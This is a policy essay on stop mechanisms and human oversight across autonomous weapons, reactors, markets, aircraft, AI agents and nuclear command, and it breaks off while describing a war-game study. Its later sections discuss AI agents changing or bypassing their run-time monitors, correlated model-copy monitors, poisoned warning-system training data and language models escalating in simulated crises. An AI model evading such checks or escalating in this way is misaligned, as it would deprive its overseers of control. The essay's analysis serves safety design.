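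The monitor's hardware must also be partly independent of the controller's. If both get their position from the same receiver, one false signal can mislead both. If the controller has another route to the arming circuit, it can bypass the monitor even when the monitor is correct.

Run-time assurance is least useful for enforcing the rule that matters most to civilians, which is to attack only military radars. A small program can compare two numbers, but this rule cannot be reduced to a comparison of numbers. Engineers can substitute a simpler rule, for instance by loading the coordinates of every known airport and hospital and blocking any attack within 500 metres of one. That would prevent some terrible mistakes, as long as the list was complete and the munition's estimate of its own position was accurate. Whether the weapon attacked a radar on the roof of an unlisted block of flats would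 still depend on the learned model.

A monitor also needs a safe state to put the machine in. Engineers call a system fail-safe if a fault or a lost signal puts it in a harmless state. A munition over open desert can do this easily by disarming itself and crashing. The safe state is less clear for a ship's gun. If the gun stops firing halfway through a missile attack, it is no danger to passing airliners, but the missiles may kill the crew.

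### The seconds in a halt command

The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, explains that the American directive puts weapons with a human on the loop in a separate category. To halt an attack, someone must notice that it is wrong, decide to stop it and send the command, and the weapon must carry out the command before it is too late, so a delay at any step leaves less time for the steps that follow.

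People can take a long time to realise that an attack should stop. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. General John Campbell, the US commander in Afghanistan, later said that the crew opened fire at 2.08 in the morning and that the charity got through to an American officer with a warning at 2.20. He said headquarters understood the mistake 17 minutes later, at 2.37, by which time the aircraft had stopped firing. The gunship had a human crew, so autonomy did not cause the delay, but an autonomous weapon would rely on the same kind of headquarters.

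Suppose, using invented numbers, that a munition takes 30 seconds from selecting a target to hitting it. Its supervisor needs 15 seconds to notice that the target is wrong and 10 more to decide to stop the attack, and the command takes 2 seconds to reach the munition. The command arrives at 27 seconds, which is in time if the munition can turn away in the remaining 3. But if the munition is diving too steeply to pull out during its last 5 seconds, the command has to arrive by 25 seconds and is 2 seconds late.

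Now suppose that ten munitions select wrong targets at the same moment and the supervisor handles them one at a time. Even if the supervisor notices all ten at 15 seconds, the second decision is not complete until 35 seconds, and the command arrives at 37, seven seconds after impact. The supervisor stops only the first attack, and the other nine go ahead. To halt all ten separately, the supervisor would have to make each decision in 1.3 seconds, less than the two seconds that operators in the earlier section spent glancing at a target, and the munitions would have to respond instantly.

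A single command to all ten would arrive at 27 seconds and solve the problem if the same reason for stopping applied to all of them, such as a ceasefire or a newly discovered fault in the recognition software. If only one of the ten targets is wrong, the supervisor must call off nine good attacks to prevent the bad one, and may hesitate. Planners can also hire more supervisors, which gives up much of the saving in staff, or space out the attacks, for example by having a munition circle for a minute after it selects a target. That delay matters little against a parked radar, but a moving launcher may be gone by the time the munition strikes.

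People who steer a weapon themselves can also have too little time to stop it. On 12 April 1999 a crew member on an American aircraft used video to guide a bomb towards a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia. The bomb hit a passenger train, killing at least ten people. NATO's commander, General Wesley Clark, said that the train came into view less than a second before impact. A critic who analysed the video argued that the crew member had longer. The committee that reviewed the bombing for the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia tribunal concluded that, even on the critic's estimate, the crew member probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react. The supervisor in the invented example needed ten seconds to decide, which is longer than any of these estimates.

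So "timely" could have a definite meaning. A manufacturer could state the last moment at which a munition can still turn away, and a ministry could measure how long trained supervisors take to get a command through with as many munitions in the air as it plans to use. If the command would arrive after that last moment, it is not a working stop condition.

### When the link is lost

A halt command is useless if the munition can't receive it. In an undated survey of the debate, The Cipher Brief makes the military case for autonomy partly on the grounds that radio links delay commands and are open to jamming and false signals, and that a captured drone might reveal its location and sensor feeds. It cites the airspace over eastern Ukraine as a place where unmanned aircraft need some autonomy to remain usable. A designer must therefore decide in advance what a munition does when it loses its link.

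Suppose, using invented numbers, that the enemy jams the link on 40 of every 100 sorties. If the munition aborts when it loses its link, the commander loses those 40 missions. If it continues, nobody can stop those 40 attacks. Suppose also that supervisors with a working link would halt one attack in twenty. Aborting would then prevent 2 attacks that supervisors would have halted, but lose 38 that they would have allowed. By the number of attacks alone, continuing looks better, but the choice also depends on what those 2 attacks would have hit.

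Officers who favour continuing can add that the 40 per cent will not stay fixed, because an enemy who learns that jamming turns munitions away will buy more jammers as a cheap air defence. Troops who have called for help against a rocket battery may die if the munition flies home. The timer and the counter still work when the link is lost. Navies have long accepted continuing as the default for wire-guided torpedoes, which can generally carry on with their own sonar if the wire breaks.

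The military argument for aborting begins with the fact that much can change after launch. Friendly troops may advance into the search area, or a government may agree to a ceasefire, and the commander has no way to update the munition. A strike on one's own side, or on the wrong side of a border, can be worse than missing 38 radars. Jamming also tends to disable several safeguards at once. An enemy who blocks the command link will often block satellite navigation too, so the munition may become impossible to recall just as its area limit becomes unreliable. This seems to me the strongest reason to abort early in a crowded area, but it is much weaker over open sea.

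Designers can also choose something in between. Under the 2012 version of the American directive, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned craft that loses communications may finish an attack in progress but must not engage any target that an operator had not already selected. Another solution is a link that the enemy can't jam. Since 2024 Russian and Ukrainian forces have flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin optical fibre, often ten to twenty kilometres long, which carries commands until it breaks or runs out.

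The December 2025 draft has no rule on lost links, but states agreed on one for a much older weapon. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines prohibits unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them.

### The numbers in the mine protocol

The CCW also has numerical stop rules. In 1996 its members amended Protocol II, which covers mines and booby-traps, and added a technical annex with limits for remotely delivered anti-personnel mines, which artillery, rockets or aircraft scatter from a distance. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that the two mechanisms together leave no more than one mine in a thousand working after 120 days.

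If an army scatters 1,000 such mines, up to 100 may therefore remain after the first month, and at most one may still be live after four months. The backup, self-deactivation, has to disable 99 of those 100, and it can do so because it works differently. The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery, and the battery still runs down if a faulty detonator prevents the mine from blowing itself up. Two fairly ordinary mechanisms can give a very low failure rate if they do not fail for the same reason. A loitering munition could combine a timer with a limited battery in much the same way.

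The rules have gaps. Remotely delivered anti-vehicle mines need such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible", and the rules set no limit on how often those mechanisms may fail. States could postpone compliance for up to nine years for mines they had already produced. The protocol also has no inspection system, so other governments mostly have to trust the failure rate a manufacturer gives.

Even a low failure rate can leave many weapons behind. American forces scattered about 118,000 self-destructing mines in Iraq and Kuwait in 1991. The US General Accounting Office reported in 2002 that a contractor clearing one sector of Kuwait had found more than a thousand that had not destroyed themselves. At the 10 per cent failure rate that the amended protocol later allowed, as many as 11,800 of the 118,000 mines could have failed.

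Governments now have a chance to set similar figures for autonomous weapons. The expert group's new mandate lets it recommend whether an instrument should become a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A hypothetical rule on duration might allow no more than one munition in a thousand to remain capable of attack five minutes after its time limit. A rule on area could set how far a weapon may travel outside its boundary, with and without jamming.

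The mine protocol's figures cover how long a mine stays dangerous, so a mine that kills a farmer on the second day still meets them. They are therefore no model for a rule on target type. To set an error rate for a rule such as "only military radars", governments would first have to agree on which other radars to put on the test range, and how many.

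## Automatic stops in reactors, markets and aircraft

Regulators require automatic stops on nuclear reactors and stock exchanges, and they expect airline pilots to be able to switch off a malfunctioning control system. All three have been needed in real emergencies. Public investigators have published detailed accounts of the failures, while armed forces publish much less about their weapons.

### How a reactor trip works

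A reactor's protection system shuts it down quickly by dropping control rods into the core, where they absorb the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes how high pressure triggers this shutdown, called a trip, in a common design in its *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. Four channels, each with its own power supply, measure the pressure in the cooling system. In each channel, an electronic switch turns off if the reading exceeds a fixed setpoint. Once two of the four switches are off, two separate logic circuits each cut the current to a coil that holds a circuit breaker closed. When either breaker opens, the mechanisms holding up the rods lose power and the rods fall.

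Electricity holds the control rods up and gravity inserts them, so a power failure shuts the reactor down. The NRC considers loss of input power the protection system's most likely failure. If electric motors had to push the rods in, a blackout would disable the stop when the plant might badly need it.

Requiring two of the four channels to agree is a compromise between false trips and missed ones. If each channel independently gave a false alarm 1 per cent of the time (an invented figure), at least one would be doing so about 4 per cent of the time, but two or more would coincide only about 0.06 per cent of the time. Voting also lets technicians test a channel while the plant is running. They set that channel to its tripped state, and any one of the other three can then trip the reactor.

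### The arithmetic of redundancy

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of the four channels fails to respond once in 100 demands, and that the failures are independent. A trip needs two working channels, so it fails only if three or four channels fail together. The chance that exactly three fail is 4 × 0.01³ × 0.99, and the chance that all four fail is 0.01⁴. The total chance that the trip fails is therefore about 4 in a million.

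Some failures have a shared cause, such as a worn part from the same batch or the same mistake in setting every channel. If each channel fails on 1 per cent of demands, and 1 per cent of those failures affect all the channels together, shared causes make the trip fail on 0.01 × 0.01 of demands, or once in 10,000, which is about 25 times the rate from independent failures. Adding two more channels would make the independent rate negligible but leave the shared rate at 1 in 10,000. Adding a backup that works differently would cut the shared rate to one in a million, if the backup fails once in 100 demands and never for the same reason as the channels.

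Almost everything therefore depends on the 1 per cent. It is hard to measure because engineers see so few common-cause failures, although one American plant had two in four days.

### The breakers at Salem

On 22 February 1983 the water level in the steam generators at Salem Unit 1, in New Jersey, fell low enough to require an automatic shutdown, but the two breakers that should have opened to shut down the reactor stayed closed. Operators shut it down by hand about three seconds later. According to the NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later risk analysis, investigators concentrated on the reasons for the manual shutdown and missed the failure of the breakers. The plant restarted, and on 25 February both breakers failed again. This time the operators intervened after 25 seconds.

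A latch had jammed in the device that opens each breaker when its coil loses current. The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the jam to excessive wear from improper maintenance. The manual trip worked because it also energised a separate device, the shunt trip, which forces the breaker open. The first device was fail-safe against a lost signal but not against a sticking latch, so the shutdown depended on the shunt trip, which needs electricity to work.

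Single breakers had failed before, on two occasions at Salem and at four other plants, according to the NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983). Westinghouse had already recommended regular cleaning and light lubrication in 1974. In each earlier case the other breaker still worked, which probably made it easier to treat the fault as a minor repair.

The NRC later put the chance of core damage from the two Salem events together at 4.6 in 1,000. It required plants of this type to connect the shunt trip to the automatic signal and to test the two devices separately, since a test that fires both cannot show that one has jammed. The Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System*, a study of data from 1984 to 1995, found that common-cause breaker failures contributed less than 10 per cent of the chance that the automatic system would fail. In most other estimates, they had been the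 main contributor. The changes seem to have helped, although twelve years is a short time to judge such rare events.

### Market-wide halts

American exchanges stop all share trading when the S&P 500, an index of large companies, falls far enough in a day. A summary on the legal site JD Supra gives the thresholds as 7, 13 and 20 per cent. A fall of 7 or 13 per cent before 3.25 pm halts trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends it for the day. The trigger is one public number, so nobody has to judge whether a panic is justified.

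In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, market-wide circuit breakers halted trading at the 7 per cent threshold on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th. They had been used only once before, in 1997, according to the lawyers von Althann, Alessi and colleagues (2020) in *2020 hindsight*. The World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that on average returns steadied and selling pressure eased once trading resumed. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, and prices might have steadied without a halt.

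A halt can also make a panic worse. In January 2016 China introduced market-wide halts at falls of 5 and 7 per cent. The market hit both thresholds on two of the first four trading days, and the regulator suspended the scheme that week. Critics argued that traders had rushed to sell before the next halt locked them in. Unlike a reactor, people may change their behaviour near a limit if they know where it lies.

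The exchanges study each halt. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a New York Stock Exchange proposal under which the exchange would keep records of circuit-breaker tests and send the SEC an analysis within six months of any halt. A similar requirement at Salem might have exposed the jammed latches before the second failure.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

A single firm can do serious damage without moving the index. Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. The SEC's account, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), comes from a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

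Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function in the router had a counter that stopped it once an order was complete. Knight stopped using the function in 2003 but left it on the servers, and in 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the old code. In July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once activated the old function. When trading opened on 1 August, that setting started the old code on the eighth server, which kept sending orders because the counter no longer stopped it.

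The router made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. The account collecting these trades had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order. At the average rate that morning, the firm's positions would have passed $2 million in less than a second. That is too fast for a person to react, but a few lines of code between the router and the exchange could have blocked the orders in time. Knight already had an automatic shutdown for certain strategies in one of its trading groups.

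Staff had to find the problem on a monitoring screen that did not display the limits, sent no alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. They had also received 97 automated e-mails about the fault before the market opened, but the system did not mark them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While the router was still trading, staff then tried to fix it by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function there too. The SEC concluded that Knight's technicians needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. If they had disconnected the router before diagnosing the fault, some customers would have lost a morning's trading.

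### The override on the 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX has a program called MCAS, which tilts the nose down if the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. In the original version, a false reading from one sensor could trigger it. Pilots could counter it with switches on the control wheel, but it could push the nose down again five seconds later. To stop it altogether, they had to use two cutout switches, which disconnected it from the motor that adjusts the tail.

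The cutout worked on a Lion Air flight in October 2018, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). After several nose-down movements, the captain used the cutout switches, and the crew completed the flight by adjusting the tail manually. On the aircraft's next flight, another crew faced the same fault. MCAS pushed the nose down more than twenty times in six minutes. The pilots kept countering it with the switches on the control wheel, but they did not fully correct the last few movements. The aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

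Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise such a fault at once and follow a standard procedure, and it did not give them specific training on MCAS, Flying magazine reported. Its simulator tests reproduced the tail movement but not the other effects of a bad sensor. On the real flights, the control column also shook to warn of a stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alarms at once would affect the pilots' response.

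After the crash, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) told crews to use the cutout and leave it in that position. In March 2019 the crew of an Ethiopian Airlines flight used the cutout, which stopped MCAS but left the nose dangerously far down and disabled the powered controls needed to correct its position. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* reports that the crew turned the system back on after the aircraft's speed prevented them from making the adjustment by hand. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

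Boeing's redesign relies less on the crew. Shepardson (2019) reported that an FAA official told Congress MCAS would not operate if the two sensors differed by 5.5 degrees or more, and that it could act only once unless the problem had been completely resolved. The sensors had differed by about 20 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees on the Ethiopian one. Comparing two sensors doesn't reveal which one is wrong, but that isn't necessary here because pilots can fly the aircraft with MCAS off.

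### Dependable stops for weapons and software agents

A dependable stop should not fail for the same reasons as its backup or the machine it stops. It should be simple enough for people to check completely and should put the machine in a state they know to be safe. They should test it regularly by the same route it would use in an emergency.

A timer on a munition is independent and simple. Radio and satellite safeguards are much harder to keep independent, because an enemy can deliberately make them fail together, and the arithmetic above assumes that shared failures are accidental. If two independent safeguards each fail once in 100 demands, both fail together once in 10,000. But if the enemy jams both on 40 of every 100 sorties, as in the earlier invented example, both fail on at least 40 per cent of sorties, and fitting four identical receivers does not help. In contested airspace, that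 leaves the weapon's own clock and battery. Testing is also harder than in a reactor. Technicians can check the timer and arming circuit of the weapon they will launch, but they can test self-destruct charges only on other weapons from the same batch. The safe state also depends on where the weapon is, since even an unarmed one may kill people if it crashes in a town.

An AI agent is a program built on a learned model that uses software tools, for instance to send messages, run code or buy things. Knight's router is a fairly close precedent, since it acted on a network faster than its owners could follow. A company could give the agent a run-time monitor that holds its passwords and cuts off its access to them after a set number of actions or amount of spending. The company could test that cutoff every week at little cost, whereas an air force can't do the same with a self-destruct charge.

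As on a munition, the monitor is useless if the software can change or bypass it. If the agent has already started jobs on another company's computers, revoking its passwords may not end them. Stopping the agent can also leave, for example, a customer database half moved from one server to another, so engineers need to divide the work into steps that each end in a usable state.

Four copies of the same model are a less reliable check on one another than their number suggests, because copies trained on the same examples are likely to share many mistakes. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy misses one dangerous action in 100, and that half of those misses are common to all four. Then at least one dangerous action in 200 gets past all of them. A spending cap is much cruder than a model, but it doesn't share the model's mistakes.

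### The European oversight duty

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires systems it classes as high-risk to be designed for human oversight. These include programs that sort job applicants or assess people's credit, and safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The Act does not apply to military systems.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Those people must also be able to bring a system to a safe halt through "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in camera footage, two qualified people must generally confirm a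 match separately before anyone acts on it.

The Ethiopian crash shows why the requirement for a safe state is valuable. But the Act does not set a maximum time for a halt, a failure rate or an interval between tests, and the abilities it lists apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Knight could presumably have met a bare requirement for a stop button, since its staff could have disconnected the router, but they had no automatic limit and no instruction to disconnect first. A law that covers both recruitment software and gas networks can hardly set a single response time, so such figures would have to come from technical standards for each kind of system.

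The oversight duty was due to apply from August 2026. In July, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties, The National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already under EU safety law, such as lifts. The European Commission had argued for a delay partly because the technical standards were late.

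## Nuclear command and human launch authority

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the people, sensors, links and procedures through which leaders receive warning of an attack and order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Engineers can let a reactor's protection system err towards shutting down, because an unnecessary shutdown does little harm beyond the lost electricity, but NC3 has no similarly safe way to err. A weapon must always work when a legitimate leader orders it, or an enemy may think it safe to attack, and it must never work otherwise. The political scientist Peter Feaver called this the "always/never" dilemma in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992). An extra lock that makes an unauthorised launch less likely can also cause an authorised one to fail.

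### Keys and codes

The American two-person rule forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon or its launch controls. In an underground control centre for Minuteman missiles, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. A launch normally also requires a matching command from a second control centre. These arrangements would stop an officer who had gone mad or changed sides, but not a valid order based on a false warning, because all the officers would receive the same correct codes.

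A permissive action link is a coded lock that blocks a weapon's arming circuit until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe in 1962, when some of those weapons were loaded on allied aircraft standing on runways. Later versions shut the user out after a few wrong codes. The protection these locks give depends on the codes people choose. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed in 2004 that the US Air Force had set its missiles' launch codes to eight zeros until 1977 so that the codes would not delay a launch. The Air Force later denied this to Congress. Britain's Trident submarines have no such lock, so their crews could launch without a code from London.

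Neither device restrains the American president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. The officers who receive the order check that it is genuine but do not judge whether it is wise. The decision to launch therefore depends on the president's judgement and on what the president has been told.

### Perimeter

American bombers in the late 1950s followed a fail-safe procedure. They flew towards the Soviet Union and turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue, so they would have returned if their radios had failed. Soviet planners worried more about being unable to retaliate than about an accidental or unauthorized launch, because an American strike might kill their leaders before they could give the order. To address this, they built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, which went on combat duty in 1985.

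Most of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on nuclear command links and later described the system to the journalist David Hoffman. According to Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), leaders activate the system during a crisis. It then uses light, radiation and ground-shock sensors to detect nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, and checks whether its links to the General Staff still work. If it detects explosions and the links have failed, a few duty officers in a deep bunker gain the authority to launch. They fire command rockets, which fly across the country and transmit launch orders to the surviving missiles.

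On this account, people act twice, when the leaders switch the system on and when the officers fire the command rockets. Viktor Surikov, a Soviet missile designer, told the American researcher John Hines in the early 1990s that his colleagues had designed a version without the officers, but that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it. It is less clear whether the officers could refuse to launch or had orders to launch once the conditions were met. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but Russia has published nothing that would let outsiders check whether officers still have a role.

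Perimeter is partly fail-deadly, meaning that a lost signal moves it closer to attack. A cut cable alone wouldn't cause a launch, because the sensors must also detect explosions. Yarynich thought the system made a mistaken war less likely, because a Soviet leader who received a doubtful warning could switch Perimeter on and wait, confident that retaliation would follow if the warning proved true. This argument is serious, but it relies on the sensors and on officers whom nobody outside could question.

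### Four false alarms

Leaders have had good reason to wait before acting on a warning of attack. On 5 October 1960 a new American radar at Thule in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The stated certainty was 99.9 per cent, according to Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013). The radar had picked up the moon rising over Norway. Officers doubted the warning partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

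On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters and other command posts showed a large Soviet attack because data from a test scenario had entered the live warning computer. Fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations directly and established within minutes that none had detected a launch.

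On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed attacking missiles, but the number kept changing and differed between command posts. Bomber crews started their engines. A faulty 46-cent computer chip had been replacing zeros with twos in messages, and it caused a second alarm three days later.

The fourth alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, told his superiors it was a false alarm, reasoning that the United States was unlikely to start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as rocket flames. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles, but his superiors had little other information at that moment. He later said he had not been sure the alarm was false.

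### What an alarm is worth

The chance that an alarm signals a real attack depends on how likely an attack was beforehand as well as on the sensor's accuracy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a warning system detects 99 per cent of real attacks and gives one false alarm in 100,000 days, and that the chance of an attack on a calm day is 1 in 10 million. Over 10 billion calm days, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and give about 100,000 false alarms, so an alarm on a calm day would have about a 1 per cent chance of being real.

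In a severe crisis the chance of an attack might be 1 in 1,000 that day. In 10 billion days like that, the system would detect 9.9 million attacks and still give only about 100,000 false alarms, so an alarm would mean about a 99 per cent chance of attack. The sensor and the alarm are identical in the two cases. If *p* is the chance of an attack before the alarm, known as the prior, the calculation is:

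chance of attack = 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.00001(1 − *p*))

The value of *p* has to come from a judgement about the other side's intentions, such as whether its leader would attack during his own visit to New York, because the sensor cannot measure *p*.

The hypothetical system also gives far fewer false alarms than the real ones did. Its rate is one in 100,000 days, or about 274 years, whereas the three American false alarms above came within twenty years, or roughly one every 2,400 days. At the American rate, with the same 99 per cent detection, the crisis alarm would mean about a 70 per cent chance of attack, leaving a 30 per cent chance that the president was about to retaliate for an attack that had not happened.

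The United States normally looks for confirmation from two kinds of sensor, typically infrared satellites and ground radars. If two of the invented systems failed independently, a joint alarm on a calm day would mean a 99.9 per cent chance of attack. But if just 1 per cent of one system's false alarms also appeared on the other, for instance because the same software processed both signals, that chance would fall to about 50 per cent. As with the breakers at Salem, shared failures matter most, and software that merges data from many sensors can create them.

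### Where AI can enter

The first place is the warning sensor. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to reduce false tracks for the US Space Force. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to classify it as a missile or not. Other software could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or flag sensor readings that look like a malfunction. Such a check might well have caught the faulty chip of 1980.

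AI can also combine the data. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has announced plans for technology that would bring together satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss, according to Agahi. Next, software could help planners choose targets and prepare the plans that a president would see. Finally, AI can protect communication links, for example by detecting intruders. This poses a smaller version of the always/never dilemma, because a detector that is too strict may block a genuine order and one that is too lax may let a forged message through.

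It is hard to tell how far any of this has gone. The commander of US nuclear forces said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, according to Daryl Kimball's speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Arms Control Association, 2026). Paul Scharre and Michael Depp told the defence website War on the Rocks (2026) that the Pentagon was giving AI in nuclear operations lower priority than AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although work continued in areas such as NC3 cybersecurity. The two accounts are compatible if the command uses AI mainly to sort data and has put little of it into the warning and launch chain.

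### Whether a human launch decision is enough

Some officials who helped write the American policy think the final decision is what matters. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked on the issue at the White House, called "no AI in NC3" a garbled version of the aim. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and detection, as long as the president still decides whether to use nuclear weapons. Isabelle Williams disagrees in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, arguing that it isn't clear what human control means if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments or need AI to keep up with fast-moving events.

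McGuire's position has much in its favour. A rule about the launch decision is clear and excludes the worst arrangement, in which software starts a war by itself. People have also always relied on machines to detect a missile attack, and officers in 1960 still doubted what the radar at Thule showed them.

Officers could doubt the false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980 because they had other evidence. In 1979 they had the warning stations' own reports, and in 1980 the changing missile counts were a clue. Software that smoothed the data before display, so that every command post saw a steady count of 220 missiles, would have removed that clue. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, makes a false warning even harder to doubt, particularly when a president has only minutes to decide.

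A confidence figure can also depend on a prior that nobody deliberately chose. Developers have no real nuclear attacks to train a model on, so they must use simulated ones. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that a system which does well in simulation may struggle in actual operations. Suppose that half the training examples are attacks, and that the finished model performs exactly as well as the invented sensor above. If the model learned those proportions, it would report a 99.999 per cent chance of attack whenever the alarm sounded, even on a calm day, when the correct figure is still about 1 per cent. The president would then be making the decision using a prior that the developers had in effect set when they chose the training examples.

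Developers could correct for this by giving the model a realistic prior, perhaps one that rises with political tension. The president would then need to know about this prior. Otherwise, a president who sees "99 per cent" during a crisis may adjust the figure upwards for the crisis, when the software has already included it.

According to RSIS, an enemy could also tamper with a warning system's training data so that the system ignores certain threats, and this might go unnoticed until a crisis. Agahi cites a conventional American strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, which killed more than 150 people on 28 February 2026, as an example of the danger of relying on AI-generated assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. A president facing incoming missiles would have less time to verify such intelligence.

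A human launch decision is therefore necessary but not sufficient. The president also needs at least one source of warning that doesn't pass through the same machine-learning software, and a plain explanation of the prior behind any probability. The list of options needs to include waiting, because an adviser, human or machine, who leaves it out makes part of the decision for the president.

### The case for more automation

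Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, two American specialists in nuclear deterrence, argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that presidents may soon have too little time to decide on a response, because hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles could shorten the interval between warning and impact. They proposed considering an AI-based system, "with predetermined response decisions", that would detect an attack and quickly direct the response. A person would still set the policy, but before the attack, as a ship's crew does before switching its gun to automatic.

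The proposal addresses a real weakness in a system that depends on one person. A missile fired from a submarine close to the coast may arrive in ten or fifteen minutes, and the president may be asleep or travelling. An enemy who believed that a quick strike could prevent retaliation might be tempted to launch one.

Yet an automatic system would act on the alarms that people have so far rejected. If the hypothetical sensor alone could trigger retaliation, the chance of at least one launch on a false alarm over thirty years would be about 10 per cent. Requiring two independent sensors to agree would reduce that to about one in a million, which supporters could reasonably call acceptable. But if 1 per cent of false alarms affected both sensors, the chance would be about one in 900. A third party that wanted a war could also try to cause such a shared alarm. Perimeter has an advantage over a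 faster system here because it waits for nuclear explosions, which are much harder to misidentify than a radar echo.

The need for such speed is also doubtful. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea that an enemy cannot reliably find, so it could retaliate hours or days after an attack. The pressure to decide quickly comes mostly from silo-based missiles, which a president might lose by waiting. The case for waiting is weaker if AI makes submarines easier to find, a possibility that ChinaTalk raised with its guests. Delayed retaliation also requires a surviving leader and a working link to the submarines. Governments can prepare for the loss of either through succession plans and airborne radio relays, without giving software the decision. In September 2019 Jack Shanahan, the general then in charge of the Pentagon's AI centre, said he strongly supported military AI but that nuclear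 command was the one area where he paused.

The case for using AI to speed up warning is stronger than the case for using it to launch automatically. Suppose a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and analysts need 8 minutes to assess the signals (both figures are invented). If software cuts the assessment to 3 minutes, the president gains 5 minutes to telephone the other side or wait for data from a second sensor. The benefit disappears if planners use the saved time to schedule an earlier launch. Kimball warns that the speed may endanger oversight of both the key decisions and the plans behind them.

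Williams recommends fail-safe reviews, regular and independent examinations of how accident, misunderstanding or unauthorised action in a country's nuclear systems could lead to the use of its nuclear weapons. The United States held one in the early 1990s, led by the former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick, and Congress ordered another in the defence act for 2022. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to hold them and to take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could assume that a system behaves largely as its designers intended and that tests can establish this. She doubts that either assumption still holds.

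Reviewers could check whether exercise data can still reach live screens, which sensors share software, and what the displays show when two sources disagree. A government can conduct such a review alone and in secret, which makes it easier to arrange than a treaty. But if the review is secret, other governments have to take its results on trust.

### Language models in simulated crises

Nobody has publicly shown that a government uses a language model to advise on nuclear launch, but researchers have tested how such models behave when they control fictional countries. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues simulated eight nations at a time, all controlled by copies of the same model. Over 14 simulated days, each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from peaceful negotiation to a full nuclear attack. They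 tested five models in three starting situations (calm, an invasion and a cyberattack) and repeated each combination ten times.

All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to start arms races. Nuclear attacks were rare and came mostly from a version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Those models are now old, so the study is mainly of historical interest, but it established the basic design.

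In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model also played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

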